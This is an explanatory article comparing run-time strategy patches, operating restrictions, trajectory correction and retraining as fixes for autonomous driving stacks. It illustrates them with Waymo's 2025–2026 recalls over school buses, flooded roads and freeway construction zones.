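# Run-time changes to driving strategy versus retraining as fixes for misbehaving autonomous vehicles

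## Where a fix can be applied in a driving stack

An automated driving system (ADS) is the software and hardware that drive a vehicle without a human driver. Several companies run taxi services with these systems on public roads, and the vehicles sometimes break traffic laws or drive dangerously. Engineers can then change a vehicle's behaviour in two broad ways. They can alter the decision rules that act while the vehicle drives, or they can retrain its learned components, whose behaviour comes from trained numerical weights rather than written rules. Rule changes are usually quicker to make and easier to read, but retraining can correct errors that rule changes cannot. The choice depends a good deal on where in the software the misbehaviour began.

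The driving stack is the software between a car's sensors and its brakes. In the classic layout, it has four stages in sequence: perception, prediction, planning and control. If a car enters a junction on a red light, a fault in any of these stages could be the cause.

Perception software turns camera images and lidar readings (distances measured with laser pulses) into a description of the surroundings. It may have labelled the red light green in low sun, or read the light for the next lane. The natural fix is to collect more such images and retrain. In the industry's early years, this could be limited to a single model. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes stacks in which one specialised model detected pedestrians, another tracked cars and a third detected when a light turned green.

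Prediction forecasts the next few seconds, mainly how other road users will move. In Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, the planner also takes account of anticipated traffic-light states (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025, *FIXDRIVE*). Perception may therefore read an amber light correctly while the forecast overestimates the time left before red by two seconds. Engineers could retrain the predictor, or leave it unchanged and make the planner leave a wider margin for errors in its forecasts.

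Planning computes the path and speed the car should follow. Apollo's planner sorts driving situations into types, such as lane following or traffic-light handling, each with its own logic and settings. The car may have read the light and predicted traffic correctly but used a wrong setting, such as an approach speed too high for the remaining braking distance. An engineer can change that setting without changing any trained weights.

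Control converts the planned path into steering, throttle and braking. If the path ended at the stop line but the car stopped two metres past it, perhaps on a wet road, the fault is probably in control, and the remedy is recalibration or an ordinary code fix. Localisation, the module that estimates the vehicle's position, could also be at fault. Shaw, Pennada and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems*, count it among the main modules of the stack. If it places the car three metres behind its true position, the car will stop three metres too late even when the brakes work correctly.

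A change late in the chain can sometimes make up for an earlier fault. Lowering the speed before junctions gives a car that brakes late more room to stop, whether the delay comes from the forecast, the settings or the brakes. It does not help if the perception software reports a red light as green, because the car will not brake for the light.

### Four kinds of fix

The possible remedies fall into four kinds, according to what they change.

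An *operating restriction* narrows the vehicle's operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather and times in which it may drive. The developer could keep its cars away from the junction where the failure occurred, or off the road when the sun is low. A *strategy patch* changes high-level decision rules, priorities or planner settings without changing the trained weights, for example by lowering the approach speed at signalled junctions. *Trajectory correction*, also called runtime enforcement, checks planned paths and commands during the drive and alters a single one when it is about to break a rule. Here it would replace a path that crosses the line on red with one that ends before it. *Retraining* is any further training that changes or adds weights in a learned component, from a small added module to full fine-tuning.

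| Fix | What it leaves untouched | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Operating restriction | The whole driving stack, including the fault | On every trip once the new limits are in force |
| Strategy patch | All trained weights, and normal driving while the trigger is absent | On later drives, each time the trigger occurs |
| Trajectory correction | The weights and the planner's way of making plans | During a drive, when a planned path is about to break a rule |
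| Retraining | Written rules and any component outside the training | From the first drive with the new weights, potentially in every situation |

A strategy patch is written before a drive and takes effect during it. In the FixDrive system of Sun and colleagues, a language model analyses the record of a bad drive offline and writes a short rule in μDrive, a small language for driving behaviour. The vehicle loads the rule before later runs. One sample rule is triggered when the car enters a junction. If the light is green and an obstacle is within 20 metres, the rule sets the planner's default speed to 30 km/h until the car leaves the junction. On a motorway, the rule stays loaded but inactive.

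A patch also depends on the rest of the stack. One condition in that sample rule is the colour of the light, which comes from perception, so a patch that should make the car brake for red will never start if perception classifies the light as green. A trajectory check that uses the same perception software has the same weakness. *ADReFT* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2025), which corrects driving decisions during the drive, was tested in a simulator that gave every system under test perfect perception, so that the results would reflect only decision errors.

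ADReFT also does not fit neatly into one of the four kinds. It is a trained network added to a driving system whose own weights stay fixed, and its output changes that system's decisions when the situation looks dangerous. Its effect on the driving system is a run-time correction, but its developers have to train and test it like any other learned component, so the work involves more than adding a run-time check.

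Researchers also classify fixes by different criteria. Cheng and colleagues call retraining "offline repair" and intervention in a deployed system "online repair". Sun and colleagues call FixDrive offline because the language model finishes its work before the car sets off, although the resulting rule takes effect while the car is driving. Shaw and colleagues adopt an older distinction from general software engineering between healing, which corrects the state of a running program, and repair, which changes the code for all future runs. A strategy patch is closer to repair because it stays in place for every later drive, while a trajectory correction is closer to healing.

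An over-the-air update, a download through the vehicle's wireless connection, can deliver any of the four: a new boundary on a map, a file of rules, a revised checking program or a fresh set of weights. Cheng and colleagues count it against offline repair that developers cannot apply it to vehicles they have already sold. For connected cars that objection no longer holds. On 22 November 2026 Tesla began to send version 15 of its FSD (Supervised) software to a first group of customers, and the update overhauled the trained driving network itself, according to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技's *特斯拉FSD V15开始推送，马斯克：驾驶能力已超越人类* (2026). (FSD stands for Full Self-Driving; in the supervised version a human driver must still watch the road.)

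The computer in the car does limit such an update. In July the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported that version 15 of Tesla's FSD would have ten times as many parameters as the version then in use, and that cars with Tesla's older computer would probably not receive it (*特斯拉FSD v15早期版本已上路，Robotaxi车队率先搭载*, 2026). For those cars, Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) describes a lighter build of version 14, which distils the driving behaviour of the newer cars into a form that works with the older cameras and computer. A retrained model may therefore reach only part of a fleet, or reach some cars in a reduced form that needs its own tests.

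The term "software update" in a recall notice or release note therefore does not identify the fix. Nedelea's *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* reports that, according to Tesla, version 15 should choose more suitable speeds in school zones and bad weather. New weights, a few written rules around the network, or both could produce that change.

### Modular and end-to-end stacks

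The red-light example has so far assumed a modular stack, in which perception, prediction, planning and control are separate programs that exchange readable messages. An engineer can find the message in the log that gave the colour of the light and check whether it was correct. An end-to-end model instead uses one trained network to map sensor data to a path, or directly to steering and braking commands. Training uses the error in the final output to adjust weights throughout the network. The network may have no internal value that corresponds to "the light is red", and no junction speed setting that an engineer could lower.

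The design of the driving stack determines which fixes a developer can apply to a misbehaving car. In a modular stack, engineers can restrict where the car drives, retrain a network, add a check after the network's output, or patch the driving strategy. With a pure end-to-end model, they have only the first three options, because a strategy patch needs an adjustable setting that the designers have provided. Tesla's speed profiles suggest that a large network can coexist with some adjustable settings, but those profiles are much less specific than a rule about obstacles within 20 metres of a green light.

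Tesla once preferred explicit modules because they were "so much easier to debug", its AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, said, but it gave them up after finding human values too hard to write down as code. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes the remark and dates the switch to a couple of years before the end of 2025. In an October 2025 post that Teslarati reported, Elluswamy described a single, continuously trained network that combines perception, planning and control. Tesla's taxis use the same family of software, and by July 2026 the Robotaxi fleet was running early builds of version 15, IT之家 reported. Tesla then listed unsupervised service in six metropolitan areas of Texas and Florida, and service with a safety driver still aboard in the San Francisco Bay Area.

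Waymo's system falls between the two designs. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), one component fuses camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions, and a vision-language model (a network that handles both images and text) interprets rare or complicated scenes. Both feed a decoder, which predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's path. The system is end-to-end in the sense that Waymo trains the components together, with error signals running through all of them. But it also produces explicit lists of objects, their attributes and the elements of the road. Engineers can compare these lists with what was actually in a scene, which lets them test one component separately from the others.

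A separate onboard layer then checks every path the Waymo network proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a backstop if a path would break them. This is trajectory correction, or close to it, in a commercial fleet. Waymo describes the layer as AI-based, so here too the check is partly learned. The company also retrains routinely. An automated critic flags poor driving in the fleet's logs, engineers generate better alternatives as training data, and the new model has to pass simulation and a safety review before release.

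Waymo told Axios, in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), that pure end-to-end systems do not meet its safety bar at its scale. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are betting that such systems can be made safe enough. Axios points out that the standard Waymo recommends would also favour Waymo, and the company has published no side-by-side test. Its narrower argument about validation still seems sound, because intermediate outputs give engineers something to inspect. The labels also exaggerate the difference between the two approaches. Understanding AI notes that Wayve's own diagram contains a "safety expert sub-system", and it cites Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov for the point that "end-to-end" describes a training method, not an architecture.

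Baidu has restructured the software of its Apollo Go taxis around a driving foundation model, a large general-purpose network, according to *AI for Good Innovate for Impact*, a publication of the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency. It is unclear from this how many separate modules remain in the cars. Version 10.0 of the open Apollo platform, which outside researchers can use, kept perception, localisation and planning-and-control as separate modules, Autonomous Vehicle International reported. FixDrive was built for open Apollo, so its results carry over most easily to stacks with an explicit planner, but the largest American fleets have been moving towards bigger trained networks.

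### Measuring whether a drive broke a rule

Whatever the design, a developer needs a way to tell whether a fix worked. Tesla claims a 25-fold improvement in critical safety situations for version 15, but Nedelea observes that the company doesn't say how far the previous version drove between critical interventions, or under what conditions. Research on repairs mostly uses a stricter test called a *specification*, which is a rule written precisely enough for a computer to decide whether a recorded drive obeyed it.

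Signal temporal logic, a common notation, combines statements about measured quantities with operators for time, chiefly "always", "eventually" and "until". Sun and colleagues give the example □(speed < 60), where the box means "always" and speed is in km/h. For the traffic laws of China and Singapore, they reuse specifications from an earlier project, LawBreaker, which are written in a language of this type.

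A yes-or-no verdict hides how close the car came. *Robustness* is a number that says by how much a drive satisfied a specification. For the speed rule it is the smallest value of 60 minus speed over the whole drive:

robustness = min over t of (60 − speed(t))

Under a rule that speed must stay below 60 km/h, a drive with a top speed of 50 scores 10, and one with a top speed of 90 scores −30. A score of zero or below counts as a violation, so a car that reaches exactly 60 breaks the rule. Only the worst moment counts, so a car that reaches 61 for an instant scores −1, the same as a car that holds 61 for an hour. In compound rules, "and" takes the smaller of two scores and "or" takes the larger. "Eventually" takes the largest value over time.

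The red-light rule has to apply at the moment the car crosses the stop line, not throughout the red phase. Suppose the rule instead required the car to be short of the line whenever the light is red, and scored it by its distance to the line in metres, negative once it has passed. A car that waits two metres short would score 2, and one that rolls three metres past on red and stops would score −3. But a car that entered lawfully on green and is still clearing the junction when the light turns red would also fail. The score also depends on the recorded colour of the light. If that comes from the car's own perception, a red light misread as green produces a passing score, so someone has to check the log against video or the signal's records.

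The drive to be scored can come from the road or from a simulator, which can run open-loop or closed-loop tests. An *open-loop* test compares the system's planned paths with recorded ones. It returns the car to the recorded driver's position at each step, so a plan that brakes half a second late shows up only as a repeated small deviation. In a *closed-loop* test, the system's actions move the simulated car, and the next sensor readings depend on its new position. The delay then carries forward, and the car may end up past the stop line. Waymo compares open-loop simulation to stepping into a video replay, where the other traffic moves but doesn't react to the car.

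This difference matters for a fix because a car that slows earlier meets different traffic from then on. Shaw and colleagues note that a stack may call each module hundreds or thousands of times in a single scenario, and that every output influences later inputs. Sun and colleagues therefore judge a patch by replaying the whole scenario with the new rule loaded and checking the new record against the same specification. They aim to make compliance more likely, without guaranteeing it.

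## Finding the cause of a violation

Engineers can tell from a negative robustness score that a car broke a rule, but not why. Suppose a driverless car passes a school bus that has stopped to let children off. Video of the violation could look the same for several different causes. The car's perception software may have missed the stop arm, the sign that swings out from the side of the bus. Its prediction software may have forecast that the bus was about to pull away. Or both may have been right, and the planner ranked some other goal above waiting.

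The fix should depend on the cause of the violation, because each remedy corrects only some faults. If a car passes a stopped school bus because it didn't detect the stop arm, retraining it on thousands of extra images of stop arms would help. If the car detected the arm but had the wrong priorities, those images wouldn't help, and changing its weights could introduce new errors. A run-time rule to stay put while the arm is out would correct the priorities, but not the failure to detect the arm.

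A fix aimed at the wrong fault can also pass its test. If engineers make the car wait ten seconds longer at every bus, the recorded scenario may end safely because the children have crossed by then. But the forecast is still faulty, so the car will misbehave again at the next bus that stops for a minute.

### Replaying the drive and substituting inputs

Engineers start by replaying the log through the same version of the software to check that the violation recurs. It doesn't always recur, because a driving system's behaviour depends on the order and timing of its inputs, as Shaw and colleagues point out in their January 2026 mapping study of debugging methods. The operating system's task scheduling can also affect the outcome, and simulators add further variation. If a violation appears in 70% of replays, there is a 30% chance that it will be absent from the next run even if the engineers'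 changes had no effect. The chance that it will be absent from five runs in a row is only about 0.2%, so repeating each test makes a false sign of success much less likely.

One 2016 method in the mapping study saves the exact internal state of a software component at the moment of failure, so a developer can reload it and go through the code step by step. Other methods simplify the scenario by cutting a long recording down to the relevant seconds, or by removing the surrounding vehicles one at a time and restoring a vehicle only if the violation no longer occurs without it. This may reduce a busy street to the car, the bus and one van.

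The engineers then go through the modules' messages in time order and look for the first wrong output, because errors pass from one module to the next. A planner that receives a false forecast, for example, may produce a bad path even if the planner itself works correctly. Forecasts are harder to judge than lists of detected objects. The log records what the bus did next, but a sensible forecast can still turn out wrong, as when a driver signals left and turns right. FixDrive, the patching system, analyses near misses as well as violations.

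The first wrong output is only a suspect. A car can mistake a distant bin for a pedestrian without any effect on its driving. To test the suspicion, engineers replace the output with the correct one, rerun the scenario and see whether the violation disappears. If it doesn't, they correct the next module's output as well. For the school bus, the tests would run like this, with each row keeping the corrections above it:

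| Correct information supplied | If the car now stays stopped | If it still passes the bus |
|---|---|---|
| The bus, its lights and its stop arm | Perception was at fault | Correct the forecast too |
| A forecast that the bus will stay where it is | Prediction was at fault | Correct the plan too |
| A plan to remain stationary | The planner chose badly despite correct information | Examine control and the software after it |

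These reruns have to be closed-loop, with simulated road users that react to the car. Otherwise, a following vehicle replayed from the log might drive through the car when it now stays at the bus.

A violation may also depend on more than one fault. Two faults can cause a violation only when they occur together, in which case correcting either one removes it. Or each can be enough by itself. If the car missed the stop arm, and its planner would have ignored the arm anyway, correcting perception alone changes nothing, and an engineer might wrongly conclude that the perception software was not at fault. It is safer to test corrections both separately and in combination. Four suspect modules give 15 possible sets of corrections, including single corrections, and each set needs repeated runs.

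A pure end-to-end model may have no message to replace. Shaw and colleagues exclude such models from their study because, in their view, debugging them is largely general neural-network analysis and gives little insight into driving faults.

### How well fault localisation works

There is little research on the subject. Shaw and colleagues searched for papers published between January 2015 and February 2025, got 6,641 results, screened the 2,000 most relevant and kept 15. Two of the 15 catalogue bugs and repairs instead of proposing a method. Of the other 13, seven are laboratory proofs of concept and six use real-world data or industrial settings.

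Shaw and colleagues define fault localisation as finding the smallest set of system elements that must remain for the failure to occur. An element can be a module, a single message or a stretch of code. DVCA, a 2024 method, is the closest match to the substitution procedure. It reruns scenarios in simulation under changed conditions to identify the module responsible for a violation, and then the specific message from that module. ROCAS, also from 2024, alters the traffic scenario and the system's internal state together, and looks for the module output that first departs from a reference run. ACAV discards the irrelevant stretches of accident recordings and uses safety specifications to identify the events that contributed to the accident.

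Most of this work narrows the search for a cause but does not complete it. Shaw and colleagues judge that, even with DVCA, it remains difficult to tie a failure of the whole system to one module's output at one moment. When a method identifies only the module or message at fault, people still have to find the faulty lines of code.

Ordinary debugging tools are of limited help until engineers know which module to examine. Many of them compare the code that runs in failed tests with the code that runs in passed ones, but most modules in a driving stack run in every scenario, so the comparison does little to narrow the search. The software also seldom stops at the faulty line when a car breaks a traffic law. Even after engineers find the fault, the repair may be large. In one of the bug catalogues, developers changed an average of 104 lines of code per repair, and failures were often concentrated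 in planning.

Relatively few studies deal with vehicles already in service, where the people investigating a fault may not have designed the software. Few researchers have released their code. Most tools also address a task that no other tool attempts, so it is hard to compare their accuracy. Developers can use these methods to narrow down the possible causes of a violation, but can't yet rely on them to choose the fix.

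### Waymo's school-bus recall

In Waymo's school-bus recall of December 2025, two parts of the software together caused a violation that neither had caused alone. Waymo gave its account in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. The recall covered 3,067 driving systems.

Waymo's software had long included features that keep a car from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. According to Waymo, these features led to the violations only after the release of 20 August 2025, which went into broad use in mid-September. That release changed how the system predicts other road users' intentions. A car would stop or begin to stop for a school bus, but the new predictions sometimes led the software to treat the car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.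 The car then set off again to clear the path while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

Waymo does not say in the filing what those predictions contained or how its engineers tested their diagnosis. But its account implies that the violation could have been prevented either by using the old prediction method, so that the car would not have judged itself to be an obstacle, or by switching off the feature for priority vehicles, so that this judgement would not have made the car move.

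Waymo could therefore have worked on the forecasts or the priorities. The filing describes a change to the priorities, after which the system no longer ranks getting out of the way above staying still for a school bus with active signals. Waymo does not specify whether it rewrote a rule or retrained weights. Changing the priorities also guards against wrong forecasts that nobody has seen yet, but the car still has to recognise that the bus's signals are active.

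The first event that Waymo later attributed to this behaviour was on 22 September 2025, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the stop arm had folded back. Waymo found the event through its own monitoring. On the same day in Atlanta, a Waymo car came out of a side street, stopped beside a school bus, then drove around the front of it, close to children who were getting off, and down its other side past the stop arm. It is unclear whether this was the same event. News outlets reported the Atlanta event, and on 17 October NHTSA opened an investigation, which it described in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Given how many miles Waymo's cars were driving, the agency judged that similar incidents had very likely happened before.

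By then Waymo's engineers were investigating a rise in such passings, and in October they identified the behaviour and wrote a correction. On 30 October Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided to send it out as a hotfix, an urgent update outside the normal release schedule. After validation, Waymo installed it on all the affected vehicles in stages from 5 to 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first known event. Waymo knew of 12 citations for the behaviour, dated from 25 September to 14 November, and of no collisions.

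Waymo's Safety Board decided on 2 December to conduct a recall, after reviewing information that included how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. The company filed the report on 10 December, when every affected car already had the new software. Because the same update contained other improvements to driving around school buses, investigators could not tell from a later fall in violations alone which change had worked.

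### After the hotfix

The school district in Austin, Texas, had meanwhile documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop driving during school bus pickup and drop-off times. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email sent on 24 November from NHTSA's defects office, Topka (2025) asked Waymo whether it had complied, whether it had a software fix and whether it would file a recall. Waymo filed a recall, but it believed its recent fixes were sufficient and refused to suspend service around schools, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

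The number of violations after the fix depends on the date you start counting from. The Robot Report found in the district's letter that five of the 19 violations came after Waymo had assured the district that software updates would solve the problem. Some of those cars may not yet have had the hotfix, which took until 17 November to reach the whole group. The Washington Times (2025) reported that school officials pointed to at least three incidents after the rollout had ended. In January 2026 the district's total was 23, and a spokesperson told Education Week (2026) that violations had continued after the recall.

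On 23 January the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends safety measures, opened its own investigation. Its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one event.

Shortly before 8 a.m. on 12 January, a school bus stopped on an undivided road in Austin to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. The car then sent a question to remote assistance, a service whose staff advise the driving system from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five ordinary passenger vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car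 set off again, but nobody crashed.

In this case a person gave a wrong answer, so the search for the cause has to extend beyond the driving stack. An engineer could replay the event with the answer "Yes" and see whether the car stays where it is. If it does, the violation depended on the agent's mistake, and the engineer would then need to find out why the agent made it. The fix for a poor camera view would differ from the fix for an agent who misread a clear view in a hurry.

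The car had stopped correctly, but it requested advice about signals that were flashing in clear daylight. Retraining the perception software might make such requests rarer, but it would not correct an agent's wrong answer. A rule could prevent remote advice from releasing a car while its own software still detects active signals. This would guard against the agent's mistake, provided the software was right.

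The NTSB has also been examining similar incidents in Austin, including one on 14 January involving a bus on a special-needs route. Its preliminary report, published in March 2026, does not determine the probable cause.

### The recall query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its first investigation and replaced it with a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the incidents that followed it, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. NHTSA marked the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

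Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" to its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) adds that the company promised to answer NHTSA's questions and favoured further discussion of how recall procedures should apply to software that changes over time. The lack of citations is limited evidence that violations have stopped, because the event of 22 September 2025 brought no citation either and the months since March include the school summer holidays.

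NHTSA's recall query is still open, and the agency has not found that the fix failed, though it could demand a new or wider recall. The published facts fit several explanations, and more than one may be true.

The hotfix may have been incomplete, covering the situations that Waymo's engineers had found in October but missing others in which a car still prioritized clearing the way over staying still. The violations in the weeks after the rollout are consistent with this, but their timing alone can't establish it. Engineers could check by replaying the later incidents. If the logs again record a judgement that the car was blocking a priority vehicle and then a decision to move, the original fault remains.

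Other violations may have had a different cause. The event of 12 January fits this explanation better, since the NTSB describes a wrong answer about the bus's signals and mentions no judgement that the car was in anyone's way. Atlanta's public schools reported six cases since May 2025 (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2025), but Waymo dates the recalled behaviour to the August release. Any case before that release must therefore have had another cause, which the hotfix may not have addressed.

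Some of the violations may also have had other causes. Austin's school district alone had issued 20 citations by 5 December, The Washington Times reported, whereas NHTSA's copy of the recall filing lists 12 that Waymo linked to the recalled behaviour. Citations issued after 14 November, the last date Waymo listed, may account for some of the difference.

The fix may also have worked reasonably well, with the later count high because it covers more time, more driving or better detection. Only eight weeks separated the first known event from the end of the rollout, while the recall query came almost a year after the rollout ended. Suppose, with invented figures, that Waymo's cars committed ten violations a week for those eight weeks, or 80 in all, and that the fix then prevented three-quarters of them. At 2.5 a week, 36 weeks of school would produce another 90, so most of the violations would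 still come after the fix. But if NHTSA's count ends early in 2026, or includes many incidents from before August 2025, the same majority would suggest that the fix was less effective.

More driving would raise the later count further. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week when NHTSA opened its first investigation. The recall query covers slightly fewer vehicles than the recall did, so this group's total mileage could grow only through more miles per car.

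Detection probably improved too. The Austin bus in the January event had cameras that film vehicles passing its stop arms, and by then the school district and two federal agencies were watching Waymo. An incident that would have gone unreported in early September 2025 was more likely to be counted a few months later. Investigators would need the number of violations per encounter with a stopped school bus, before and after 17 November 2025 and sorted by cause, to separate these effects from a weak fix.

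## Restricting where the vehicle drives until a fix is ready

Engineers can take weeks to find the cause of a violation, and a developer with cars on the road usually cannot wait that long. An operating restriction can start the same day because it doesn't require a diagnosis. If the cars mishandle closed freeway lanes, the developer can take them off freeways without knowing whether perception, prediction or planning is at fault.

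Developers can mark a road or ramp as unavailable on the map, so that the software plans a route around it. They can also hold cars back or recall them when rain or flooding looks likely, or exclude a whole class of road, such as freeways. None of these restrictions needs new driving behaviour, because the cars can already take another route or stay parked.

But a restriction works only if the car or its operator can recognise the excluded condition in advance. Freeways are easy to recognise because they are fixed and mapped. School pickup times, when Austin's school district wanted Waymo's cars off the road, are fairly easy too. Planned roadworks are harder, since the operator depends on someone else's closure schedule and crews may not keep to it. Flash floods are harder still, and the operator gets no notice before a police officer steps into a junction to direct traffic.

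When the warning is unreliable, the developer must either lose business or miss some of the danger. Suppose, with invented figures, that a city gets 30 forecasts of heavy rain a year and its streets flood after three of them. A developer that stops service at every forecast avoids all three floods but loses 27 safe driving days. If it waits for an official flood warning, it may lose only four days, but one of the floods may start before the warning is issued.

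### The flooded-road recall

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road in San Antonio, Texas, where the speed limit was 40 mph. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on, and the flood swept it into a creek. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo describes the defect: on faster roads, the car may slow but not stop when it detects a lane that may be too deeply flooded to cross. Perception therefore worked at least partly, and the main fault seems to lie in how the car responded to what it detected.

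Waymo restricted its cars that same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep them away from places and times with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. It applied the limits to all 3,791 affected vehicles. Its Safety Board decided on a recall four days later. The restriction left the defect in place, so a car that met deep water on a fast road could still drive into it. Waymo wrote in its 6 May filing that it was still developing the final remedy. NHTSA replied on 11 May with *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), which marked the remedy as not supplied and required an amended report.

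The restriction failed a month after it began. On 20 May, more than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour, and an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded road and stood there for about an hour before Waymo recovered it (Quartz, 2026). The streets had flooded before the National Weather Service issued any flash-flood warning, watch or advisory. The Next Web reported that Waymo's weather monitoring relies partly on those alerts and so had no signal to act on. Waymo told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (AJC, 2026) that the alerts were "just one of the inputs" to its monitoring, which would mean that the other inputs did not give enough warning either.

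Cars that are already out when a flood starts also need somewhere safe to go. One Atlanta passenger told the newspaper that her taxi first got stuck when it tried to pull over for safety into a flooded church car park. Waymo did not answer the newspaper's question about how a car would respond to a flood not caused by weather, such as one from a burst water main. Weather-based restrictions could not keep cars out of that kind of flood, even with a perfect forecast.

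After the flooding in Atlanta, Waymo turned to a much blunter restriction and suspended all service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston (AJC, 2026). San Antonio had already been without service since late April (Claims Journal, *Waymo Suspends Service in Atlanta as Robotaxis Stumped by Floods*, 2026), and by 25 May service was suspended in six cities (Semafor, *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding*, 2026). Atlanta's service returned before the end of the month. By Waymo's account, only one car there had needed recovery and a "handful" of others had been held up for a time. The company therefore gave up days of business in several cities to avoid what may have been a small number of incidents, which still seems reasonable when the known defect can put a car in a creek.

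In May, Waymo was working on further software updates for flooded roads, according to TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. It is unclear whether the company has since delivered the final remedy.

Waymo was still relying on restrictions in November. It had tracked in advance the storm that reached San Francisco on 18 November, and it reduced the number of cars on the road, but it did not pause the service until about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026), an entry in a register of AI incidents. By then some cars were in trouble. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that one stopped on Oak Street in front of water spouting from manhole covers and blocked one of the few lanes still open to other drivers. Stopping was better than what the San Antonio car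 had done. But the recall concerned faster roads, so a stop on a city street is weak evidence that Waymo has corrected the defect.

Waymo acted earlier for the next storm. It agreed to pause its San Francisco service from Monday 23 November, ahead of heavy rain and unusually high tides, according to *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm* (St. Clair, 2026).

### Freeway construction zones, April to June 2026

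Waymo's trouble on freeways began in Phoenix, Arizona, where one car on 11 April and five on 19 April failed to recognise signs closing a ramp and drove past them into construction zones. Road crews had planned these closures, so in principle Waymo could have known about them before the cars set off. Its Field Safety Committee began reviewing the events on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until the company had put in place what it called operational mitigations, including better awareness of freeway closures. Waymo gave this account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

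Waymo had relaxed the restriction by 18 May, when seven of its cars drove between the cones marking a closure and entered freeway lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. The committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving again, this time until engineers had found and dealt with the root causes. Quartz reported that Waymo stopped using freeways in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami but kept driving on ordinary streets there. This kind of ban disrupts service less than a citywide suspension, though passengers lose the fastest route for longer trips.

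The Safety Board asked for more information on 1 June and decided on a recall a week later. The recall covered the 3,871 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system that could use freeways without a driver. In its 17 June letter, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), NHTSA recorded the freeway restriction as the interim measure and the remedy as still under development.

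Waymo amended *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* on 2 July to describe the finished remedy. It had begun installing the new software on 16 June, resumed freeway driving on 25 June and updated the last of its driverless vehicles by 29 June. Freeway driving therefore resumed before the whole fleet had the update. Waymo does not say whether it limited freeway trips to updated cars.

### Two faults behind one kind of incursion

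Waymo reported to NHTSA that the incursions happened because the software gave too much weight to avoiding other dangers on the freeway, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. As with a car that passes a stopped school bus, the two faults can look the same on video but need different fixes.

Two cars might each steer between cones into a closed lane to avoid a lorry that has broken down in the open lane. The first car detects the cones but does not classify the lane as closed. The second classifies the lane correctly, but its planner treats the lorry as the greater danger. Engineers could train the first car's perception on more examples of closures, or add the closure to its map. The second car needs a different ranking of dangers, so that it brakes behind the lorry instead.

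Waymo's incursions seem to include both faults. The company attributes those in Phoenix to a failure to recognise closure signs. For the Bay Area, it names both faults, joined by "and/or", and does not say how many of the seven cars had each. The mitigations after Phoenix gave Waymo better information about closures but would have done little to stop a car that recognised a closure and entered anyway. This may partly explain the Bay Area incursions.

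The June remedy dealt with both faults. The new software recognises freeway construction zones better and gives them more weight against other hazards. It also slows the car when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone. Slowing limits the harm if the car enters a zone despite the other two changes. The software can slow the car on weaker evidence because slowing unnecessarily usually loses only a little time, although needless braking on a fast freeway carries some risk. Waymo does not say whether it made any of these changes with written rules or with retrained weights.

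Besides changing the car's driving software, Waymo changed its operations to identify planned construction zones better and keep cars out of them, and it gave its remote assistance staff more ability to help a car that had entered one. Routing a car away from a planned closure helps with both faults because the car never reaches the cones. But when a crew closes a lane at short notice, the outcome still depends on what the car recognises and how it ranks the dangers.

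### The return to freeways and the second ban

The incursions resumed, at least in Waymo's published count, fourteen weeks after the return to freeways. The company reported eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none with a collision or an injury, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The last three incidents probably involved the three cars that drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, that week.

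A day after the Burlingame incursion, a Waymo car tried to pass California Highway Patrol officers who were running a traffic break, a rolling roadblock that slows all the vehicles behind it. The car drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way. A traffic break moves along the road and may have no cones or signs, so a better map or better recognition of construction zones might not have helped.

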